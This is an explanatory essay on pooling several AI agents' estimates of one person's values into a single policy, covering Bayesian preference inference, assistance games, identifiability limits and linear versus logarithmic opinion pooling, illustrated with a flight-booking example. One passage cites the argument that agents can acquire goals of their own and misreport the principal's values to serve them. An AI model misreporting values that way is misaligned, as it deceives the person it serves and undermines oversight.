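# Aggregating several AI agents' estimates of a human's values into one policy

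## Several agents, one person's values

An AI system that acts for a person, called the principal, needs an estimate of what the principal wants. People rarely give a full account of what they want, so the system infers it from what they do and say. Many systems now consist of several agents, all acting for the principal, and these agents reach different estimates when they have seen different information or interpret the same information differently. The system can still take only one action at a time, such as booking one flight or sending one reply. Aggregating the estimates means turning them into a single policy, which is a rule for what the system does in each situation.

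Most of the tools for this problem are older than AI agents. Statisticians and philosophers have worked for decades on merging experts' probabilities. The simplest rule is a weighted average, which Dietrich and List trace to a 1961 paper and perhaps to Laplace in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014). Voting theory offers results about combining choices, and machine learning offers methods for inferring what someone wants from their behaviour.

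### Ana's trip

Two agents are booking a trip for Ana. They consider three value hypotheses, each a possible complete account of what she wants. Under A she wants the cheapest flight, under B the fastest, and under C a balance of the two. Agent 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25, while Agent 2 gives them 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. The agents disagree sharply about A and B but give C the same probability.

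Each hypothesis has a reward function, which represents what the principal wants by giving each outcome a numerical score. Suppose three flights are on sale and score as follows.

| Flight | Score under A (cheapest) | Score under B (fastest) | Score under C (balance) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap, slow | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Fast, expensive | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Middling on both | 4 | 4 | 10 |

An agent that is unsure which hypothesis is true can rank the flights by expected utility. It multiplies a flight's score under each hypothesis by the probability it assigns to that hypothesis, then adds the results. For agent 1, the cheap flight gets 0.70 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.0, the middling one 5.5 and the fast one 1.5. For agent 2, the fast flight gets 8.0, the middling one 5.5 and the cheap one 1.5. Acting alone, agent 1 would book the cheap flight and agent 2 would book the fast one.

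### How an agent infers what someone wants

The agent starts from a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before it has any evidence about Ana. For each hypothesis it also needs a likelihood, the probability that Ana would have acted as she did if that hypothesis were true. It then uses Bayes' rule to get the posterior, its probabilities after the evidence, by multiplying each prior probability by the matching likelihood and rescaling the results to sum to one.

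Agent 1 could have reached its numbers by starting with one third on each hypothesis and then finding that Ana took a slow, cheap flight last spring. It puts the probability of that choice at 0.84 if A is true, 0.06 if B is true and 0.30 if C is true. These sum to 1.20, and dividing each by 1.20 gives 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. Agent 2 has a different booking on file, in which Ana paid extra to fly non-stop, and gets its numbers from the same calculation with the probabilities for A and B swapped.

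The likelihoods have to come from a model of how people choose. The usual one, Boltzmann rationality, makes an option exponentially more probable the higher it scores:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here r(c) is the score of option c, and the sum runs over every option the person could have chosen. β measures how reliably the person chooses the option with the highest score. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option.

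*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that the same formula covers many kinds of behaviour, provided the agent works out what the person could have done instead. When a person chooses a flight, the alternatives are the other flights on the screen. When they give an instruction, the alternatives are the other things they could have said, and the agent first has to translate each possible instruction into the behaviour that would satisfy it. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do scores badly. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) applies the idea to flight booking. Each request from the user updates a posterior over how much price, carrier and other features matter, and the agent uses that posterior to choose among flights the user has not commented on.

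Some evidence of a person's values requires less inference. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) separates explicit preferences, which the user states, from implicit ones, which the agent infers from behaviour or context. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that uses explicit preferences. When a user corrects a coding agent, the system stores the correction as a rule with a stated scope, which it can revise after later feedback.

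An agent can misjudge a person's values even when its evidence is free of noise. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight-recommendation task with 624 simulated users. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly was right about new flights 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. People playing the assistant went from 39% to 47%, where guessing would give 33%. Most of the language models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, barely improved after the first round. The 81% matters most for aggregation because it is roughly the best any assistant could do after five honest, noise-free choices. Two agents that have each seen only a few choices will therefore often be wrong even if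 they reason correctly.

### The assistance game

The standard formal model of this situation is the assistance game, which Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) introduced under other names. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows at the start what the reward depends on. The assistant therefore benefits from finding out, and it gains nothing by deceiving the human, because its reward depends on what the human wants and not on the human's approval. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant this way to help build houses in the game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. In simulation it cut the human's building actions from about 200 to 158. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke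 off one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. The standard game has one assistant with one set of beliefs, so it doesn't cover the case where two assistants have watched the same player and reached different conclusions about the house.

### Why the agents disagree

Two agents with the same evidence, prior and model of human choice would compute the same posterior, and there would be nothing to aggregate. When agents disagree, they must therefore differ in at least one of these three.

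The agents have different evidence almost by design. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, describe a common arrangement in which a supervising agent splits a task among sub-agents and combines their outputs, for instance by a vote. Each sub-agent has its own limited context window, so what it has read becomes private information. One of Ana's agents may have her calendar and the other her bank statements.

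Priors differ too, often without anyone having chosen them. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that language models without special training tend to fall back on crude assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. An agent that assumes this would lean towards A before Ana had done anything.

Models of human error are the least visible source of disagreement. Suppose two agents each start with a probability of one third on A, B and C, and both see Ana pick the cheap flight from the table above. If an agent sets β to 0.3, its posterior is about 0.83 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.13 for C. If it sets β to 0.1, which assumes Ana makes many more errors, the same choice gives 0.53, 0.20 and 0.27. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a case with a wider gap. A human and a robot build one of two shapes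 from blocks. Placing a block at the side is the only good move towards the first shape and one of two good moves towards the second. Suppose the human wants the first shape and makes that move. A robot that starts with a probability of 0.30 on the first shape, and assumes the human is just trying to build the shape, can reach at most 0.46, so it builds the wrong one. A robot that assumes the human is choosing moves in order to be understood can identify the right shape from the same move.

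These causes need different remedies. If two agents have different evidence, each has useful information, and a good rule should combine it. If one agent has a bad prior or a false model of Ana, including its estimate mostly adds its error.

### Three places to combine

We can combine the agents' views as probabilities over hypotheses, as reward functions, or as recommended actions. The choice matters, as the example of Ana's flights shows.

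The system can average the agents' probabilities with equal weights, which gives 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The expected utilities are then 4.75 for the cheap flight, 4.75 for the fast one and 5.5 for the middling one. The system therefore books the middling flight, which was neither agent's first choice.

If each agent instead hands over the reward function of its favourite hypothesis, and the system averages those two columns of the table, the cheap and fast flights score 5 each and the middling flight scores 4. It has gone from first to last, because the 0.25 that both agents placed on C disappeared when each reported only its best guess. (Had each agent passed on a probability-weighted average of all three reward functions, the result would have matched the average of the probabilities. That works here because both agents use one table of scores. Reward functions that agents learn separately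 may not even share a scale.)

If the agents vote on actions, one votes for the cheap flight and one for the fast flight, so the vote is tied and the middling flight gets no votes. Actions are the easiest thing to collect, since every agent produces them, but they carry the least information. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) point out that many different beliefs lead to the same choice. Using the flight task of Qiu and colleagues, they also decoded a language model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. In a model trained on users' true choices, those beliefs held more information about the user than its recommendations used. A system that pooled only that model's recommendations would lose the unused information.

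### Estimating one person, or compromising among many

The two agents are not parties to a negotiation, even though the middling flight looks like a compromise. A distinction from Dietrich and List shows why. One can justify a collective opinion on epistemic grounds, because it reflects the evidence or tracks the truth, or on procedural grounds, because it represents the individual opinions fairly. When some individuals are more reliable than others, they should count for more on epistemic grounds, while on procedural grounds each individual might have a claim to equal weight.

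The epistemic standard is the natural one when there is only one principal. Suppose we learn that Ana's employer used her account to make the non-stop booking in agent 2's file. We should then discount agent 2's opinion, perhaps entirely, and this isn't unfair to agent 2 because it has no stake in the flight. The middling flight wins in the example because it does tolerably under A and B and very well under C, which makes it a sensible hedge against ignorance about Ana.

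Now suppose Ana and her colleague Ben must travel together, and Ana wants to save money while Ben wants to save time. Even perfect knowledge of what both want would not resolve the conflict. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this case. Someone has to make an ethical choice of welfare function, such as the sum of everyone's rewards or the reward of the worst-off person. People also gain a reason to mislead the robot that serves them. If the robot will mostly act on its own later, a theorem of Gibbard's implies that any deterministic scheme leaves room for strategic behaviour unless it lets one person dictate the outcome or limits the possible outcomes to two. When all the agents are trying to serve only Ana, she has no motive to deceive them.

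In practice, the separation is imperfect. Rauba and colleagues argue that AI agents can acquire goals of their own. An agent that does may report Ana's values in a way that serves those goals, so honest reporting becomes a problem even with one principal. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that training on many people's pooled preferences pushes a model towards a middle position that may satisfy none of them. An agent trained this way starts from that compromise when it estimates Ana's values.

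### Is there a fact to estimate?

All of this presupposes that one of the hypotheses about Ana is true, or at least closer to the truth than the others, and that evidence can show which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot show it. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Even if the observer knew that behaviour perfectly, any reward function could be paired with a planner that produces it, because the planner could ignore the reward function and output the observed behaviour regardless. Ana's run of cheap bookings could mean that she wants cheap flights and shops well, but it fits equally well with her wanting fast flights and always picking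 the wrong one.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simpler story does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward function together. Some absurd pairs are among the simplest by this measure, such as one whose reward function gives a point for whatever Ana does. The exact reverse of the sensible story, in which Ana wants the opposite and plans to get as little of it as possible, is about as short as the sensible story because it takes only two minus signs. The argument depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that the sensible story is longer than the absurd ones remains a conjecture. But the minus-sign argument is hard to dispute, and it is a problem for choosing by simplicity even without that conjecture.

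Later work has found the same gap in more realistic settings. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the data are comparisons between pairs of options, which may reflect what people noticed and what they pick by default as well as what they value. For any candidate reward function, some pattern of defaults reproduces the data exactly, so neither a bigger model nor more comparisons can determine which function is right. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result for people who learn from experience but register it in a distorted way. For example, someone who registers only 80% of their good experiences and no false ones will see an option that goes well half the time as going well 40% of the time. They will behave exactly like an unbiased person for whom 40% is the true rate.

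There are several replies, and they work to different degrees.

One approach is to observe the person in more varied circumstances. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2021 proof that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward function up to a constant. But the proof addresses an older ambiguity and assumes that the observer already knows the rule by which the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises because nobody knows that rule.

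Armstrong and Mindermann's own reply is better. They see "no reason for despair", because people judge each other's wants and lapses all the time and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions about reasonable behaviour that they did not learn by watching. Designers can build these assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative, into an agent. Even a modest assumption helps a good deal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still discovering what they like. If the observer knows only that the person's mistakes fade over time, it can learn their favourite action in each situation and little else. If it can assume Boltzmann rationality, it gets a guaranteed bound on its error about the whole reward function. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues favour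 a richer assumption, that people do about as well as limited time and brainpower allow. Armstrong and Mindermann had already called that route extremely difficult in practice.

The other good reply is to do more than watch. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that passive observation cannot distinguish two cases that generate the same history, however long that history is. It lists what can: reliable statements from the person, interventions, or justified limits on which cases to consider. Biechy and colleagues show how an intervention might work. If the observer makes an option fail several times in a row, an unbiased person drops it, while a person with strong confirmation bias sticks with it. This test can fail for the fixed filter in the example above. Asking Ana is easier and kinder, but her answer helps only if one assumes that she knows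 what she wants and means what she says. This assumption is also normative, though it is easy to accept.

Pooling several agents' estimates cannot supply the missing assumption. If both of Ana's agents interpret her bookings as competent shopping, their agreement is not evidence that she shops competently. If one agent thinks she is a careful shopper and the other thinks she is careless, further bookings may never resolve their disagreement, so it makes sense to ask her which is right.

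Ana may also have no settled preference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values shift with something as slight as question order. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses incommensurable options, where neither is better but they are not equal. If Ana cannot decide between the cheap flight and the fast one, a small discount on the cheap one can show whether she is indifferent. If she were, five euros off would tip her towards it, so if she is still torn, she did not see the flights as equal. No reward function can represent this, because a reward function gives every option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or ordered. Hypothesis C does not capture it, since someone who wants a balance definitely prefers the middling flight.

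Some apparent cases of this are not real ones. Ana may want cheap flights for holidays and fast ones for work, in which case the hypotheses only need to include the occasion. Preferences that change over time can also be handled, within limits. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives learning methods with performance guarantees for a person whose preferences differ from round to round, as long as the changes do not depend on what the assistant does. A minority of philosophers also hold that a hard choice is always a case of not knowing how the options compare, which would mean there is still a fact to estimate.

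When Ana really is torn, the agents can still estimate that she is, but they can't use expected utility to decide what to do about it. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is entirely appropriate for choosing between leisure trips to Lisbon and Barcelona, but clearly inappropriate for a choice that shapes a life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should aim at the ideal of a good assistant instead of at its user's preferences. They accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Booking a flight is an especially good candidate, since anyone who buys a ticket is already trading money against time.

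## Linear pooling

If reward functions can represent what Ana wants from a flight, her agents disagree only about how probable each function is. The obvious way to merge their probabilities is to average them. A linear pool does this with weights:

$$P(h) = w_1 P_1(h) + \dots + w_n P_n(h)$$

Here P<sub>i</sub>(h) is the probability that agent i assigns to hypothesis h. The weights are fixed and non-negative, and they sum to one. Equal weights give the average from the flight example, which is 0.375 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.25 for C. C gets the lowest probability, although it is the only hypothesis to which neither agent assigns a very low probability.

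The average is also the distribution closest to the agents' distributions, if closeness is measured by the weighted sum of squared distances. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) prove this for continuous quantities in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*. Other measures of distance lead to other rules, so the case for averaging usually starts from axioms instead.

### Why two axioms force averaging

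An event is any set of hypotheses. For example, "A or B" is the event that Ana does not want a balance. Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the agents' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires that if all the agents have identical probabilities, the pooled probabilities are the same as theirs. Aczél and Wagner in 1980, and McConway in 1981, proved that with more than two hypotheses, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both.

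Dietrich and List call this surprising, since eventwise independence seems to allow a different formula for every event. The reason it doesn't is that probabilities have to add up. Let D<sub>A</sub>(x) be the pooled probability of A when the agents' probabilities for A form the list x, and let y be their list for B. A and B exclude each other, so

$$D_{A \text{ or } B}(x + y) = D_A(x) + D_B(y)$$

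Suppose every agent gives B zero. This can happen when the agents also agree about everything else, and unanimity preservation then makes the pooled probability of B zero, so D<sub>B</sub>(0) = 0. The equation therefore reduces to D<sub>A or B</sub>(x) = D<sub>A</sub>(x). If every agent gives A zero instead, the same argument shows that D<sub>A or B</sub> equals D<sub>B</sub>. All the events therefore share one formula D, and D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). The only functions that satisfy this equation and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums, and unanimity preservation makes the weights sum to one.

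The argument fails with only two hypotheses, because "A or B" is then certain and the equation constrains the pooling rule much less. The median is then a possible rule, at least for an odd number of agents. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) suggests it as a pool that is less sensitive to outliers. If three agents give A 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the medians are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which sum to one. With three hypotheses, the medians may not sum to one. If each agent puts 0.8 on a different hypothesis and 0.1 on each of the others, all three medians are 0.1 and their sum is 0.3.

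The theorem also rules out trusting each agent more on the subjects it knows, which a designer might well want to do. Suppose agent 1 has Ana's bank statements, so we give it a weight of 0.8 on hypothesis A. Agent 2 has her calendar, so it gets 0.8 on B, and the two get equal weight on C. The pooled probabilities are then 0.57, 0.57 and 0.25, which sum to 1.39. Rescaling them would make the pooled probability of A depend on the agents' probabilities for B and C, violating eventwise independence.

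Dietrich and List offer two practical arguments for keeping this property. It lets a group split a large problem into small ones and pool each separately, and it stops anyone from changing the pooled probability of one event by adding other events to the list. The second argument has some force here because designers choose how finely to divide the hypotheses. If they split C into "balance, leaning cheap" and "balance, leaning fast", a linear pool still gives A a probability of 0.375.

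However, eventwise independence excludes relevant information from the pool. Both agents give C a probability of 0.25, so every linear pool does too, whatever the weights and whatever the agents think about A and B. But it surely matters that each agent has nearly ruled out the other's favourite. Dietrich and List similarly object that there is no reason why the pooled probability of a composite event such as "snow or wind" should not depend on what people think about snow and about wind.

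One response is to stop asking for probabilities of composite events. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, Dietrich and List (2017) consider groups that assign probabilities only to the propositions they care about. For many such sets of propositions, linear pooling is still the only method that satisfies independence and a suitable unanimity condition, but for others some non-linear rules satisfy them too. One application is to probabilities that one option is better than another. Ana's agents could each report the probability that she prefers one flight to another.

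### When the average is exactly right

Suppose Ana writes "keep this one simple", which could mean that she doesn't want to spend much or that she doesn't want to change planes. Agent 1's probabilities are correct on the first reading and agent 2's are correct on the second, and there is no reason to favour either reading. The probability of B is then 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.375, which is the linear pool of the two agents' probabilities with equal weights.

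Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the general condition. Averaging is exact when the agents' reports describe alternative cases, only one of which holds, and each agent's weight is the probability of its case. In their example, the answer to a question about "Cambridge" is yes with probability 0.30 for one of the two cities of that name and 0.80 for the other. If the question is equally likely to mean either city, the answer is yes with probability 0.55.

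Averaging is also exact for frequencies estimated from separate samples, a case Maynard-Reid and Chajewska (2001) consider in *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs*. Suppose one agent has seen 30 of Ana's trips and found that she took the cheapest flight on 60% of them, while another has seen 10 different trips and found 20%. Together they have seen her take the cheapest flight on 20 of 40 trips, or 50%. A linear pool gives the same result if it weights each agent by its share of the data, 0.75 and 0.25. This would suit a system estimating how often Ana puts price first, but it is less help in deciding which single hypothesis explains all her trips.

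Neither condition holds in the original example. Agent 1 has seen one booking and agent 2 another, and both bookings are evidence about the same person, Ana. Averaging tends to understate the combined strength of such evidence. Tammet and colleagues calculate that if two agents start from even odds and independent evidence takes each to 0.80, the probability given all the evidence is 0.94. The average is still 0.80.

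They also measured the cost of using the wrong rule by simulating a bettor who splits all their money between yes and no in proportion to the pooled probability. When the reports came from independent evidence, a bettor who averaged them typically had 54% as much money after ten rounds as one who knew the right probabilities. When the reports instead described alternative readings, a bettor who multiplied them as if they were independent evidence did worse than someone who never bet.

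### The pool as a lottery

A linear pool can be read as a lottery over agents. You draw one agent at random, with chances equal to the weights, and adopt its probabilities. Before the draw, your overall probability for each hypothesis equals its pooled probability. Expected utilities average in the same way, so the cheap flight's 4.75 is halfway between agent 1's 8.0 and agent 2's 1.5.

However, it would be a mistake for the system to hold the lottery by drawing an agent and letting it book the flight. Ana would get either the cheap flight or the fast one, each with an expected value of 4.75 under the pooled probabilities. If the system uses those probabilities to choose a flight itself, it books the middling one, which has an expected value of 5.5.

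The average is also more accurate than the lottery. Suppose we measure an agent's error by the squared distance between its probabilities and the truth, counting the true hypothesis as 1 and the others as 0. If A is true, agent 1's error is 0.155 and agent 2's is 1.455, so an agent drawn at random has an expected error of 0.805. The equal-weight pool has an error of 0.594. The difference, 0.211, would be the same if B or C were true, because it equals the agents' mean squared distance from their average. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, call this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. It guarantees that whenever the agents disagree, the equal-weight average has a lower error than the expected error of a random draw.

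Beating a random draw is a weak guarantee. In this example agent 1 alone would have been far more accurate than the average. Elkin and Pettigrew add that no other rule has the same guarantee, but they prove it only for quantities that could take any value. Here one of three hypotheses must be true, so other probabilities, such as 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, also beat the random draw whichever hypothesis is true.

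### Vetoes and lost independence

Suppose Ana has told agent 1 that speed doesn't matter to her, so it gives B a probability of zero. If agent 2 gives B 0.70, the equal-weight pool gives it 0.35, so agent 1 can't veto B. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) counts this as a disadvantage of linear pooling. This is a disadvantage if agent 1's zero reflects real knowledge, but if agent 1 has misunderstood Ana, it prevents one bad estimate from ruling out the correct answer.

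Linear pooling can also make two claims dependent when every agent considers them independent. Two claims are independent if learning that one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose agent 1 assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of "Ana wants a cheap flight" and "Ana wants an aisle seat", agent 2 assigns 0.2 to each, and both agents consider the claims independent. Agent 1 then assigns 0.64 to both being true, and agent 2 assigns 0.04. The equal-weight pool assigns 0.5 to each claim and 0.34 to both being true, whereas independence would require 0.25. Under the pool, learning that Ana wants an aisle seat raises the probability that she wants a cheap flight from 0.5 to 0.68.

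This correlation is right if exactly one agent has read Ana correctly, because the aisle seat then suggests that it is agent 1, who thinks she wants a cheap flight. The correlation is harder to justify if the agents have separate evidence about her. Elkin and Pettigrew take the loss of independence seriously, citing an argument by Kyburg and Pittarelli that a group whose pool creates such correlations will accept a set of bets on which it is certain to lose.

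Dietrich and List are less worried that linear pooling can fail to preserve independence, because almost every other standard rule has the same defect and they think only independence that reflects causal structure deserves protection. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska go further and show that agents can agree that two features are independent when they aren't. In their example, two agents each have six observations, and the features look independent in each sample. In the combined twelve observations, the features are slightly correlated, and the linear pool reproduces that correlation exactly.

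### When the order matters

Ana then makes a remark that both agents hear, perhaps a complaint about long layovers. The remark has likelihood 0.2 under A, 0.8 under B and 0.5 under C. The system can pool the agents' probabilities and then update on the remark, or let each agent update and then pool the results.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 after updating | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
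| Agent 2 after updating | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Update first, then pool | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Pool first, then update | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

A rule is externally Bayesian if pooling before updating always gives the same result as updating before pooling. The linear pool is not externally Bayesian, although the logarithmic pool gives the same result in either order for Ana's remark. With the linear pool, the system still books the fast flight in both orders. But if the likelihoods had been 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, it would have booked the fast flight after pooling first and the middling one after updating first. Someone who controlled when Ana's remark reached the system could then choose which of the two flights it booked.

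Madansky showed in 1964 that linear pooling generally gives different results depending on whether we pool the agents' probabilities before or after updating on the evidence. With two agents and fixed weights, both orders give a hypothesis the same probability only if one agent has all the weight, the agents assigned the same probability to the evidence, or they assign the same probability to the hypothesis given the evidence.

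The word "fixed" matters here. Before Ana spoke, agent 1's probabilities implied a 0.305 chance of her remark (0.70 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5), and agent 2's implied 0.695. A result of Raiffa's from 1968, which Elkin and Pettigrew use to defend linear pooling, says how the weights should change. Multiply each agent's weight by the probability it gave the evidence E, then rescale:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\, P_i(E)}{\sum_j w_j\, P_j(E)}$$

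The weights become 0.305 and 0.695. Pooling the updated probabilities with these weights gives B a probability of 0.305 × 0.131 + 0.695 × 0.806 = 0.60, so the order of pooling and updating no longer matters. If a weight is the probability that an agent has the right reading of Ana, changing the weights this way is Bayes' rule applied to the agents, and the failure of external Bayesianity with fixed weights is no objection to averaging. But if the weights are equal because every agent deserves an equal say, one remark from Ana gives no reason to change them, and the order still matters.

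### Fairness and accuracy

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling has a procedural justification but no epistemic one. They see eventwise independence as democratic because it makes the group's view on an issue depend on its members' views on that issue. Unanimity preservation likewise makes the group accountable to its members. Ana's agents have no claim to be represented, so these reasons give little support for using linear pooling in a system that serves her.

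Unanimity is a doubtful requirement when agents have separate evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% confident about a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Averaging lowers the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though the colleague's opinion seems to support the dosage. A linear pool can never assign a higher probability than its most confident member does.

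One argument for linear pooling does appeal to accuracy. Pettigrew proved that for any other pooled probabilities, there is an alternative that every agent expects to be more accurate. For example, each of Ana's agents, using its own probabilities and the squared-distance measure, expects the plain average to be more accurate than the earlier 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Elkin and Pettigrew think this matters when every member must be able to endorse the group's opinion. I don't expect it to persuade Ana, because each agent makes this judgement without the other's evidence.

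To best estimate her values, a system should use what all the evidence supports, and neither agent has seen all of it.

Averaging can also conflict with Bayes' rule. Suppose the system would adopt either agent's probability for A if it heard only from that agent. Several researchers have noticed that it cannot then follow Bayes' rule and adopt a weighted average when it hears from both, unless it is certain that they will agree. Suppose agent 1 reports 0.70. For the system's probability to stay at 0.70 while it waits for agent 2, it must expect agent 2's report to average 0.70 as well. The same holds with the agents swapped, and both conditions can hold only if the two reports are certain to be equal.

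The result does not apply to Ana's ambiguous message. Agent 1 might have misread the message, so the system would not adopt agent 1's probabilities if those were all it had.

### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the usual choice when nobody knows which agents are better. *CUSP* (2026), a method for combining answers from several vision-language models, uses them because the models' measures of uncertainty may be badly calibrated or impossible to compare. Equal weighting is also simple, and *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of the forecasting literature, found that simple combinations often work reasonably well relative to more complex ones.

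Designers who want unequal weights often set them by hand. *ANCHOR* (2026) combines two probabilistic models with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 when they run on one version of the language model Qwen2.5, and 0.5 each on a larger version. It also describes Bayesian model averaging, in which a model's weight depends on how well it predicted the evidence, much as in Raiffa's rule. That quantity is hard to compute, so *ANCHOR* approximates it by multiplying the model's probabilities for the two possible outcomes. This product has little to do with how well the model predicted the evidence, because it is largest when the model gives both outcomes equal probability. A model that gives an outcome a probability of 0.5 gets almost three times the weight of one that gives it 0.9.

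Another option is to weight the agents by how well they do on a test. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* describes Cooke's method, which scores experts on an initial exercise for both calibration (how well their probabilities match observed frequencies) and how informative they are. A cruder method uses only ranks, so three experts get weights of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. For Ana, the test questions would be past choices that the agents had not seen. She may have made only a handful of bookings, too few to tell a good agent from a lucky one.

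*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimates the reliability of language models without an answer key. When each model gives a single answer, its vote gets the weight

$$w = \log \frac{\pi m}{1 - \pi}$$

where π is the probability that the model is right and m is the number of wrong answers available. With three hypotheses, a model that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 2.08 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 1.10. A model that is right a third of the time, which is chance, gets zero. Below that the weight is negative, so the model's vote counts against its answer. A linear pool cannot do this, since the least it can give an agent is zero.

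These methods produce weights but don't establish what the weights mean. Tammet and colleagues' weights are probabilities that an agent's case holds, while Maynard-Reid and Chajewska's are shares of the data. Romeijn, in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, shows that under certain assumptions linear pooling is equivalent to a Bayesian update on other people's opinions, with weights that reflect how far those opinions tend towards the truth. *Testimony as evidence* also defends averaging as a way to learn from testimony, but concedes that this requires an "extremely nuanced interpretation" of the weights. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* derives the best weights for some problems in which the agents share a prior and their data overlap or are otherwise dependent.

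A weight's meaning determines what should change it. If agent 1 reads another hundred of Ana's emails, its share of the data increases, but the chance that it understood "keep this one simple" may not.

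## Logarithmic and multiplicative pooling

When a rule multiplies the agents' probabilities, one very low probability can cancel a high one, which helps any hypothesis that all the agents find fairly plausible. C benefits because each of Ana's agents has nearly ruled out the other's favourite. No linear pool can give C this benefit.

### The logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool raises each agent's probability to the power of that agent's weight and multiplies the results:

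$$P(h) = c\, P_1(h)^{w_1} \times \dots \times P_n(h)^{w_n}$$

Here c is the number that makes the pooled probabilities sum to one. The weights are again non-negative and sum to one, so with two equally weighted agents each power is 1/2, a square root. A gets √(0.70 × 0.05) = 0.187, B gets the same, and C gets √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25. Multiplying by c turns these into about 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, so C now comes first. The middling flight's expected utility rises from 5.5 under the linear pool to 6.4, while the expected utility of each of the other two flights falls from 4.75 to 4.6.

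Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the probabilities. A language model gives each possible output a score, called a logit, then exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. Averaging the logits of several models is therefore a form of logarithmic pooling.

Unlike a linear pool, a logarithmic pool depends on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. Suppose we again split C into a cheap-leaning and a fast-leaning half. Agent 1 divides its 0.25 into 0.20 and 0.05, and agent 2 into 0.05 and 0.20. Each half gets √(0.20 × 0.05) = 0.10 before rescaling, and C's total falls from 0.40 to 0.35. Elkin and Pettigrew give a similar example, in which two people both put the chance of a dry day at 0.5. Their pooled chance is 0.52 if the alternatives are heavy rain and light rain, and 0.50 if the only alternative is rain. In Ana's case the finer division helps somewhat because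 it reveals a disagreement about C that the coarser one hid, but there is no obvious point at which to stop dividing.

The logarithmic pool can also favour a value that every agent considers unlikely. Suppose two agents estimate the most that Ana would pay. Agent 1's distribution is a bell curve centred on €200 and agent 2's is centred on €600, each with a standard deviation of €50. A linear pool keeps both peaks. The equal-weight logarithmic pool is a single bell curve centred on €400 with the same standard deviation, although both agents considered €400 extremely unlikely. *LLM-Prior* (2025), which proposes logarithmic pooling for priors written by separate language-model agents, counts a version of this behaviour as an advantage. If every agent's distribution is log-concave (a class of single-peaked curves that includes the bell curve), so is the pool. This is convenient when the agents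 roughly agree, but when they don't, two peaks better describe the available information about Ana's budget.

### Why the order stops mattering

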